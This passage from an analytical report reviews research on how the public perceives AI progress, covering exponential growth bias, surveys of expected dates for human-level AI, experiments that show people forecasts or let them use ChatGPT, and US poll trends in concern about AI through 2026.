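Common measures of AI progress could still encourage the intuition. Scores on a test with a maximum of 100% have to level off as models approach it, even if the models are still improving. Someone who follows AI through such scores would see one flattening curve after another. But the Lollitoss participants were predicting how people learn, so the idea that anyone thinks about AI this way is only a conjecture.

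Expecting a slowdown isn't always a mistake. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most or all real cases of exponential growth eventually hit a limit, and that a logistic curve, which flattens near that limit, may be the better long-run model. In Meikle's experiment, the bank promises its rate for 40 years, so a low guess is wrong. But when asked about pollution or an epidemic, a participant might guess low because they expect governments to step in, and the researcher would count that answer as bias.

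### What reduces the error

Plotting exponential growth on a logarithmic scale can greatly improve people's estimates, because each doubling takes up the same height and steady growth becomes a straight line, which people extend well. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each judged 20 graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated most when the scale was linear and the epidemic was far advanced, while many of their estimates from logarithmic graphs were close to the target. Levy and Tasoff found that a simple graphical aid had no effect, but their participants were valuing investments rather than extending a curve, and could already use whatever tools they liked, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A drawback of logarithmic graphs for judging risk is that the step from 64 hours to 128 looks no bigger than the step from one minute to two.

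People should estimate growth better when they are given a doubling time instead of a growth rate, because they have fewer steps to compound. Schonger and Sele use the example of an outbreak that starts with 974 cases and grows by 9% a day, which is nearly the same as doubling every eight days. After 30 days, the correct total is about 13,000. Someone who ignores compounding and adds 9% of 974 each day gets about 3,600, while someone who adds 974 every eight days gets about 4,600. By this calculation, a doubling time reduces the error but leaves most of it.

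A less obvious method is to show the inverse of the quantity. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people did considerably better when the same process appeared as a decreasing series, in both numbers and graphs. Even so, only about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave answers that met the statistical standard. For AI, the inverse could be the number of tasks a 128-hour project must be split into so that none is longer than the model's time horizon. In the example, this number is 64 today, then 32, then 16, and reaches one after three years.

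Waiting for more evidence may not help. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* found that people who saw more points of a series did not continue it any better. If that is right, adding another dozen models to METR's chart would make the trend more certain for a statistician without making it easier for anyone else to extend. Feedback could help more, because it shows people how far off their forecasts were. But Levy and Tasoff say earlier attempts to correct the bias had mixed results, and most people have never written down a forecast about AI that could be proved wrong.

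Working through the steps is more promising. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports an experiment from March 2020 in which intermediate sums reduced the bias. The equivalent for AI would be to ask people to estimate the horizon after six months, then a year, and so on up to three years.

Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish mistakes in arithmetic from mistakes about what to calculate. A calculator can fix only the first kind. Their participants also greatly overestimated their own accuracy, and people who are confident in a wrong forecast have little reason to look for a better one. How much participants would pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much it would have helped them.

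These remedies improve people's answers to problems set by researchers. The evidence for some of them comes from a single experiment, and the problems were about diseases, money or abstract series. Someone can calculate 128 hours correctly and still not believe it, or believe it and not be worried.

### The missing growth rate

The laboratory studies don't quite support Samuel Hammond's charge of "exponential blindness" about AI in the FAI essay. Participants in those studies had a growth rate, or a series of numbers from which to calculate one. Most people have probably never seen either for AI, and they can't miscalculate the effect of doubling if they don't know that anything is doubling.

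Another of Meikle's experiments suggests what rate people might assume. Meikle asked 802 Americans how much more intelligent computers become each year and offered five answers, from 1% to 250%. About 60% chose one of the two lowest, 1% or 25%. Someone who assumed 25% a year and compounded it correctly would expect a 2-hour horizon to reach 3.9 hours in three years, while someone who knew about the six-month doubling but ignored compounding would expect 14 hours. In this example, not knowing the rate leads to a much lower forecast than even the most extreme exponential growth bias.

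The comparison is rough because the question defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, which METR doesn't measure. Many participants may also have had no view until they saw the list. People may not use a rate at all when they think about AI's future, which would help explain why the laypeople in Meikle's survey of dates didn't expect human-level AI later than experts did.

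A survey experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. One group would read only what AI can do now, a second would also learn the doubling time, and a third would be given the calculated figure of 128 hours. If the second group's forecasts rose as much as the third's, people's main problem would be not knowing the rate. If only the third group's forecasts rose that far, their main problem would be working out what the rate implies.

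## What the public expects, and what changes when people are told a forecast

When pollsters ask the public when very capable AI will arrive, people often give early dates, sometimes earlier than those experts give. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people ignore where AI is heading, because people who don't know how fast AI is improving, or who underestimate what steady doubling leads to, should expect it to arrive late. But the dates depend heavily on the wording of the question, and people who give an early date aren't necessarily alarmed by it.

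### Early dates, and one survey without them

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely machines were to become better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, according to *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their 2019 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Zhang and Dafoe also combined the answers using the method of a 2016 survey of AI researchers. By that method, the public predicted a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

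The researchers were judging a harder milestone, machines better than all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained a 35-year gap, and pointed to a 2017 pilot survey in which Americans also gave early dates. But the pilot asked about AI as intelligent as an average human, so it doesn't show what the public would have said about the harder milestone.

Meikle predicted that laypeople would give later dates than experts, but they didn't. In 2017 American online workers gave a median of 2040 for an even chance of AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Meikle put the experts' median at 2045, citing a survey by Müller and Bostrom (2014), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. That survey's median for all experts was actually 2040, with medians from 2040 to 2050 across its four groups, so laypeople and experts differed little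 or not at all on the date for an even chance. They differed more in their certainty, with laypeople giving a 90% chance by 2055 and experts only by 2075. The experts had also answered at least four years earlier, before much of the progress that laypeople could have heard about.

The earliest dates come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults. In 2023 its median respondent expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI in 2032, according to the Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

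Swedes gave very different answers in a survey from the summer and autumn of 2024, reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). About a quarter of the randomly sampled adults took part, 1,026 in all. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. But 82.6% expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs, so respondents weren't sceptical about AI in general.

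| Survey | Milestone | Typical answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meikle, 2017 | Does most professions as well as a typical human | Even chance by 2040 |
| GovAI, 2018 | Beats the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | 54% likely by 2028 |
| AIMS, 2023 | "AGI", with no definition | Two years, leaving out "never" |
| AIMS, 2023 | "Human-level AI", with no definition | Five years, leaving out "never" |
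| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | Does all types of jobs as well as humans | Never (72%) |

### How the question shapes the date

Even specialists' forecasts can shift by decades depending on how the milestone is described. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be fairly close. The Swedish question also asked about jobs, and Fors Connolly and colleagues think this may have made their respondents more sceptical.

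The Swedish survey also asked whether each development would happen at all before asking when. Americans in the AIMS survey could answer "never" too, but the reported medians exclude those answers. If the Swedish "never" answers are also excluded, nearly half of the remaining respondents expected AI that can do every job within ten years. Their median is 11 to 15 years ahead, between 2035 and 2039, which is close to what Meikle's participants said. The same Swedish data can therefore support the headline "most people think it will never happen" if the "never" answers are counted, or "people expect it by the late 2030s" if they are not.

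Leaving out a "not sure" option has a similar effect. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a paper on the AIMS survey, 38% of respondents said that AI could be sentient (able to have experiences such as happiness and suffering), 38% weren't sure and 24% said it never could. When the same people were asked how many years away sentient AI was, without a "not sure" option, only 10% chose "never". The other 90% gave a number of years or said that sentient AI already existed, though only 38% had said it was possible. Many of the dates in such surveys may be guesses by people who would have chosen "not sure".

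Zhang and Dafoe's format also encourages guessing in another way. Someone with no opinion about the next ten years might choose a probability near 50%, which looks like a forecast of an even chance by 2028. Respondents gave higher probabilities for later years, so they weren't answering at random, but the 54% may reflect uncertainty more than a belief that the technology was close.

An early date for AGI can also reflect a judgment of AI's current level. The AIMS survey didn't define AGI, and respondents expected it three years before human-level AI, so many probably took it to mean something not far beyond ChatGPT. In another wave of the survey that year, a fifth of respondents thought some AI was already sentient. People who overestimate today's capability, C(t), and believe current systems are close to AGI will give an early date without extending any trend.

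Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In a pilot survey of 100 people, Meikle found a median date of 2055 for self-driving cars to account for 90% of the miles driven in the United States. That is 15 years after the date other participants gave for AI that could do most professions, which presumably include driving a taxi. The time it takes to replace a country's cars could explain the gap, but probably not many people had that in mind. In Sweden, 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, a larger share than expected machines that could do every job. Perhaps films have made runaway superintelligence easier to imagine than machines that can do ordinary jobs.

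People who know more about computers don't give earlier dates, though they would be expected to if ignorance of the trend made everyone else's dates later. In the GovAI survey, respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median probability of 73% by 2068, compared with 88% for the whole sample. Swedes who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later, though the correlation was weak (0.14).

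Many people in 2018 expected advanced AI soon, but there was not much opposition to it. Zhang and Dafoe's median respondent thought high-level machine intelligence more likely than not within ten years, and 34% of respondents expected it to do more harm than good. Yet only 27% opposed developing it, while 31% were in favour. By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 63% of AIMS respondents supported a ban on smarter-than-human AGI. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, and AIMS respondents also tended to agree with whatever the survey put to them. For example, 71% supported regulation that slows AI development when asked about support, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition, a total of 108%. Still, short timelines were common in both years, so they can't alone explain why opposition was so much weaker in 2018.

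### Telling people when AI will arrive

In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an early date for AI causes worry by randomly dividing 2,440 US adults into four groups. They assigned the dates at random because people who worry about AI may also be quicker to believe that it is coming, so an ordinary survey can't show which causes which. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060 and to be capable of replacing people in many kinds of work, including nursing, teaching and programming. The fourth group saw no date. Everyone then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their worry about losing work, and said whether they supported various policies.

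The article appeared in *The Journal of Politics* in 2025. According to its abstract, in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three forecast groups combined were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern. No forecast increased support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. The university's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that the forecasts hardly changed people's views of when jobs would disappear, and that only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about losing work.

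The 2060 forecast had the clearest effect, although it was the most distant. Someone aged 40 in 2024 would be 76 by then and probably retired, whereas the 2026 forecast threatened nearly everyone with a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more credible. A distant threat that many people believe can raise average worry more than an urgent one that hardly anyone believes. Suppose the 2026 forecast raises worry by ten points among people who believe it, and the 2060 forecast by only four. If one reader in ten believes the first and half believe the second, average worry rises by one point in the 2026 group and two in the 2060 group.

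Chance could also have produced this pattern. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 610 people, and a rise in average worry had to reach roughly 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A rise of 0.12 in one group would then be significant and a rise of 0.10 in another would not, although they are almost the same size. Since the three groups together were more worried than the control group, perhaps any expert warning about automation worries people slightly, whatever date it gives.

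The experiment is good evidence that a date alone has little influence. It is weaker evidence about trend lines, because participants got the experts' conclusion without the measurements behind it. They could only trust the date or reject it, and Menon and Zhang didn't test whether a more credible source would have made a difference. Those who doubted the 2026 forecast have also been right so far, since the year is nearly over and teachers and nurses are still at work.

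### Accepting the growth rate but not the result

In three further experiments, Meikle tested whether people reject what a trend implies when they dislike it. The first used the assumptions of the 802 Americans who chose a yearly growth rate for computer intelligence, so they couldn't dismiss the forecast by distrusting an expert. They had first said how intelligent computers were compared with humans, from a million times less to a million times more. Meikle calculated what their two answers implied after 50 years. For example, anyone who put humans 1,000 times ahead and chose 50% growth a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants rated their agreement with their result from 1 to 7. For a randomly chosen half, every question was about chimpanzees instead of humans.

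In the second experiment, 639 people read four predictions about technology, such as that machines will be able to do most human tasks by 2060. One group read only the prediction. Another also read that this would give people the freedom to pursue their passions, and a third that it would create mass unemployment. In the last experiment, 909 people read that the number of jobs computers help with, or the number in which they replace humans, was growing by 50,000 a year, by 10% or by 50%. They then rated a prediction that computers would eventually help with, or take over, nearly all jobs, leading to either prosperity or poverty.

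The table shows average agreement in each experiment. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The d values for the first experiment were calculated for this report from that experiment's averages and standard deviations.

| Comparison | Less welcome result | Other result | Cohen's d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers overtake humans or chimpanzees, all participants | 4.29 | 4.54 | 0.16 |
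| The same, for people who chose growth of 50% or more | 4.31 | 4.89 | 0.36 |
| Prediction with a bad consequence or none | 3.66 | 4.16 | 0.39 |
| Prediction with a bad or a good consequence | 3.66 | 4.15 | 0.38 |
| Computers replace or help workers | 3.48 | 4.09 | 0.34 |

These differences are all statistically significant and in the direction expected from motivated reasoning, but they are modest. With a d between 0.34 and 0.39, a random person from the group with the more welcome result would agree more strongly than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In the first experiment, even people who learned that computers would overtake humans averaged slightly above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so they leaned towards agreeing and "reject" is too strong a word.

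Participants may also have disagreed for reasons unrelated to their wishes. A computer 600,000 times more intelligent than a human is a more extreme idea than one 600,000 times more intelligent than a chimpanzee. Faster growth rates produced even stranger results. If a computer starts out 1,000 times less intelligent than a human and its intelligence doubles every year, after 50 years it will be about a trillion times more intelligent than a human. Someone might accept the growth rate for now but doubt that it could last 50 years, or doubt that "a trillion times more intelligent" means anything.

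The second experiment has a related problem, because the good and bad versions each add a consequence that people may think unlikely. A person can believe that machines will do most of today's tasks by 2060 and that new jobs will replace the old ones, as some economists do. That person would reject the prediction of mass unemployment without any wishful thinking. Adding a good consequence didn't raise agreement above the level for the prediction alone, so people showed no general eagerness to believe good news.

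Meikle's final hypothesis was that dislike of the result would make exponential growth bias worse. The gap between welcome and unwelcome predictions should then have widened with faster growth, but it didn't widen significantly (p = 0.28). With only about 150 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small increase in the gap, as Meikle acknowledges. People agreed less with the prediction based on 50% annual growth than with the one based on 50,000 jobs a year (3.63 against 3.99), but the predicted dates also differed. The slow version predicted that computers would reach essentially all jobs by 4516 and the fast one by 2055, and people could reasonably feel more confident about what can happen in 2,500 years than in 40. The 2055 date also doesn't match the arithmetic, since 50,000 jobs growing by half each year would pass the study's total of 125 million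 in 2038.

Only part of this work seems to have reached a journal. *Unaware and Unaccepting*, a six-page article by Meikle and Bonner, appeared in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* in 2024. A University of Kansas press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, mentions two experiments and says that people rejected unwelcome results even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves, which is the design of the first experiment above. The release also quotes a question that is not in any of the dissertation's studies, asking people to imagine that AI equals human intelligence in 20 years and say how positive they feel. The other two experiments in the dissertation, which had larger effects across all participants, are therefore probably unpublished elsewhere. The release also makes an error that shows how hard exponential growth is to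 grasp, valuing a penny doubled 64 times at more than $184 billion when the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

### Messages about extinction

Campaigners have tested forecasts as a way of getting people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 people messages on six themes, with three messages for each: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages.

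Messages about jobs did best, messages about children were also highly effective, and messages about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues say it did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

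The test shows only which messages people find more compelling than the others, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion. Participants had to choose a worst message whenever they chose a best one, so some theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. Every group saw messages, and nobody had the chance to sign anything. The experiment also didn't test any of the three psychological reasons, and the first fits the results badly. The themes of weapons of mass destruction and children both did better than existential risk, although both can involve death. When focus groups talked about children, they repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. People seem willing to think about death when they can picture how it would happen.

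Most of the job losses people fear from AI haven't happened yet, so a message about jobs also relies on a forecast. The result therefore doesn't simply show that present dangers persuade people more than future ones. The difference may be that people know what losing a job is like but have never lived through a takeover by machines.

A longer conversation can change people's views more than a single sentence can, at least with people who have come to listen. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

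Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

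This audience was far from typical. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023. There was no control group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and people who have just listened to someone for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. Newcomers changed their minds most and experts hardly at all, as one would expect if people were responding to arguments that were new to them, but newcomers might also be easier to pressure. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so the change may not have lasted.

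### What nobody has shown people yet

None of these experiments showed people measurements of AI's progress. No published experiment seems to have shown a random group of the public a graph such as METR's and then asked them to rate the risk. Two registered trials are related. *Anticipating AI* (2026) examines how beliefs about technological progress affect what people decide to learn, and *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* is a planned survey of 1,500 people that a Cornell University ethics board approved in June 2026.

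A graph of AI progress might persuade people who would ignore a forecast date. People who hear "experts expect this by 2030" have to decide whether to trust the experts, while people who see the data can extend the curve themselves and need to trust only the measurements. The graph could also backfire, since people underestimate curves that bend upwards and might come away expecting less progress than the experts predict.

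### Disbelief, distance and wishful thinking

Distance from everyday experience seems to matter more than distance in time in explaining why forecasts have so little effect. According to construal level theory, people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones, and a common inference is that distant dangers feel less pressing. If so, the 2026 group in Menon and Zhang's experiment should have been the most worried and the 2060 group the least, but that isn't what happened. The low ranking of existential risk in the message test fits an explanation based on familiarity, though the test didn't vary familiarity separately from the other differences between extinction and unemployment.

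Disbelief explains Menon and Zhang's results better. If readers had accepted that AI would replace teachers and nurses by 2026, they should have brought forward their own estimates of when jobs would disappear, and they hardly did. But the results don't show why readers disbelieved the forecast. Some may have distrusted the experts, while others may have judged that ChatGPT, as it was in March 2024, was nowhere near replacing a nurse. Only the second group would be judging AI by its demonstrated capability, and the experiment can't separate the two.

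Motivated reasoning probably plays some part, given Meikle's experiments. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave randomly chosen people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market. The findings were reassuring, and concern fell. Wishful thinking could explain why this information changed people's minds more than a date for transformative AI did, though people may simply have found it more convincing. The information raised or lowered support for policies depending on what people had believed before. If the same happened in Menon and Zhang's experiment, opposite changes could have cancelled out, leaving the lack of an average effect on policy support that they found.

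However, much of the public is pessimistic about AI, which suggests that wishful thinking isn't the main influence on its expectations. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about what AI and automation will do to jobs. In Sweden, 40.9% of people expected AI to cause a very large rise in unemployment, and 40.3% expected it to bring a major improvement in living standards. Nearly half of AIMS respondents agreed in 2023 that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Some may have agreed out of habit, but they can't have found the idea too unpleasant to accept. A new warning also has less room to raise concern when so many people are already pessimistic.

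Wishful thinking may have more influence on what people expect for themselves. Most of Arntz and colleagues' respondents saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. In a Gallup survey that Meikle cites, most Americans likewise expected AI to eliminate jobs but not theirs. Most people could be right to expect both mass unemployment and to keep their own jobs, because unemployment of 25% would be a disaster for a country but would leave three-quarters of workers employed.

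None of the three explanations explains very well why the forecasts didn't change people's policy views. People in Menon and Zhang's forecast groups were somewhat more worried overall, but no more supportive of retraining programmes or a basic income. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest a reason. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who thinks this way could believe a forecast completely and worry about it, but respond by retraining rather than by supporting a new policy.

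## What changes after people see or use capable AI

In the experiments on forecasts, telling people when advanced AI would arrive changed their opinions very little. If people judge AI by its demonstrated capability, seeing or using a capable system should change their opinions more and make them more concerned. But a large British experiment found that using AI made people less concerned. Repeated polls show a sharp rise in concern around the time ChatGPT spread, but no comparable jump after later, far more capable systems.

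### An office test with ChatGPT

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK three short office tasks in July 2023. Participants improved an email about a dispute at work, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about their jobs, AI and social policy.

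Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs or more negative about AI, although the researchers had predicted both. Users were no more likely than non-users to expect to lose their job within five years, whether to a machine or to someone better with technology. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them or had more benefits than drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it.

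The average alone makes the result for jobs look clearer than it is. In the group without ChatGPT, 13% of women and 8% of men feared losing their job to someone with better technical skills. In the group with it, the figures were 7% and 10%, so the average combines a fall among women with a possible small rise among men. With about 500 people in each group and so few who feared losing their jobs, the experiment could easily have missed an overall change of three points.

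These results go against the prediction that seeing AI's abilities raises concern, but people may still have been judging AI by what they saw. Haslberger and colleagues describe the public discussion at the time as alarmist. Someone who had read the warnings but hardly used ChatGPT may have imagined something much more powerful than a program that edits emails. Using it would then have lowered their estimate of what AI could do, and so made them less afraid. Most users rated ChatGPT as useful, but they could still have found it less frightening than its reputation had led them to expect.

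All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used them and only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week. The researchers therefore think the effects would be larger among complete beginners. ChatGPT in July 2023 was far less capable than the agents of 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a system that works alone for hours. People might see such a system more as a replacement than a helper.

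Although users weren't more worried about their own jobs, they were more supportive of government training programmes and slightly more supportive of state help for the unemployed. They also placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to benefit from AI themselves but were concerned about people who wouldn't. The researchers didn't ask participants how much they worried about other people's jobs, so this is only one possible explanation.

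Menon and Zhang's forecast dates made Americans slightly more worried about losing work but no keener on retraining, almost the reverse of the demonstration's effect. A forecast therefore affected worry about jobs more than a demonstration did, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The comparison is rough because the two experiments took place in different countries and asked different questions.

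What people learn about a technology may affect their views of it more than whether they read about it or try it. Haslberger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gallego and others, in which people who read about the risks of new technology became more supportive of slowing it down. People who used ChatGPT for help with an email became less supportive of limits.

### Users, onlookers and listeners

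In ordinary polls, the difference between users and non-users is much larger. In June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 27% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 47% of all Americans. Weekly users made up about a third of Americans, so the figure for everyone else must have been about 56%. Using ChatGPT changed answers in the British experiment by ten points at most. Most of this 29-point gap therefore probably exists because people who like AI choose to use it, unless months of regular use have a much larger effect than a single session.

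Watching others use AI doesn't seem to reassure people. YouGov (2026) found in March that 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all adults. Seeing AI used may have put them off, or they may have avoided using it because they already disliked it.

People can use AI regularly without trusting it with important decisions. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 27% of Americans use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

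A demonstration may affect people partly because it is vivid, and a description can be vivid too. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports randomised studies of a tool that uses AI to create personalised what-if scenarios, which make a distant policy risk feel close. The tool shifted attitudes on satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations more than a standard written scenario did, but the difference was only 0.16 on science funding. The researchers suggest that people had firmer views on science funding, since political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in those views as in views on satellite cybersecurity.

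The studies weren't about the risks of AI, but they suggest that a vivid account of the future could influence people who haven't yet made up their minds. Kestin and Soares report that at the Harvard event in March 2026, the audience's median estimate of the risk from AI rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion, without any demonstration of a dangerous system.

### The same questions, year after year

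Polls can show whether real events had the effects that experiments suggest, but only if pollsters ask the same question each time. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, which lowers the share with a positive view. Our World in Data, which published the article, says comparable long-run data on opinions of AI are rare.

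The table shows four questions that pollsters have repeated in the United States. The first row uses Pew Research Center results compiled in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), the second is from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and the third is from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The fourth is from YouGov, and its figures combine people who were very or somewhat concerned. Where a cell has two figures, the earlier one comes first.

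| Share of Americans | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | – | – | – | – | 44% | 55%, 53% |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | – | – | 46%, 43% | 39%, 36% | 37%, 43% | – |

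The largest change in the table is the 14-point rise in Pew's figure between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the rise fits the idea that a demonstration changed people's minds. The Sentience Institute's AIMS surveys, which covered 1,232 adults in late 2021 and another 1,169 between April and June 2023, show a similar change. The second group saw AI as significantly more of a threat and expected sentient AI sooner.

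Pew's wording changed slightly after 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognizing speech or pictures as examples. But Pew's figure rose by only one point between 2021 and 2022, so the new wording probably doesn't explain the later jump.

A fifth series is harder to use because its start date is unclear. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who see AI mainly as a risk to their quality of life rose from about 33% to 49% by January 2026. The organization dates its first survey to 2020 in one place and August 2023 in another. If the later date is right, ChatGPT was already well known when the series began, so the rise can't be a reaction to its release.

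### More capable AI, but no more concern

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI stopped rising after 2023 and stayed between 50% and 52% for about three years, while AI kept improving. At METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, the time horizon doubles about eight times in three years, to roughly 250 times its original length. If concern followed capability at all closely, it should have kept rising.

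One possible reason is that people didn't notice how much AI had improved. Gallup asked in 2023 and 2026 whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. The share who said "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. In 2026, Americans still rated AI below people on every task that Gallup had asked about in both years. People who see only a small improvement have little reason to become much more worried, so the lack of change in worry is compatible with people judging risk by what they think AI can do now.

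Pew's question may also miss growing concern, because someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. The steady total also hides differences by age. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 but fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Both groups lived through the same releases, so AI's capability alone can't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

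Expectations about jobs may partly explain why concern rose among the young. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it rose only from 69% to 72%. Many of the younger group are looking for their first job, and many of the older group will retire within those 20 years. But this doesn't explain why concern fell among the older group.

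Concern about extinction fell over 20 months while AI improved. On 3 April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. The share was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 39% in a later survey (YouGov, 2024). MarketingProfs reports 36% for a YouGov survey that ended on 3 December 2024. Based on METR's estimate that the time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grew about 25-fold over those 20 months.

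The fall makes more sense if warnings had pushed the first figure up. On 22 March 2023, twelve days before the first poll, the Future of Life Institute began asking AI experts to sign its open letter calling for a six-month pause. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) quotes newspaper articles from that year warning that AI threatened the survival of civilization or might replace their readers. Some people may have stopped worrying about extinction as the news turned to other topics. Pew's more general measure of concern didn't fall, so perhaps ChatGPT permanently changed how people felt about AI in daily life, while the warnings temporarily raised their fear of extinction. That is a guess based on two questions from different pollsters.

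By June 2025 the extinction figure was back up to 43%, from 37% in March. YouGov gives a margin of error of about four points for the June survey. If the March margin was similar, the rise is barely statistically significant. Anyone can join YouGov's panel, and Roser leaves out such polls because they can be badly biased. But a constant bias would affect the level of concern more than the trend.

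### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its hacking ability made a strong impression on officials, but it's hard to see any effect in these polls. The share of Quinnipiac respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, before the announcement. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell seven points and the share expecting more good than harm fell four. Much of the rise may have come from people forming an opinion for the first time.

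In Quinnipiac's first AI poll after the announcement, in September, the figure was 53%, two points lower than in March. Pew's June figure was two points higher than a year earlier, which could easily be chance. Gallup recorded an eight-point rise in early May, about a month after the announcement, but its previous survey was in 2025. Given what Quinnipiac found, most of that rise could have happened before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of the model.

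This isn't a very good test of whether demonstrations matter, because few people saw one. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. Everyone else could read that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, but couldn't try it. For most of the public, it was closer to an expert warning than to ChatGPT, which anyone could use.

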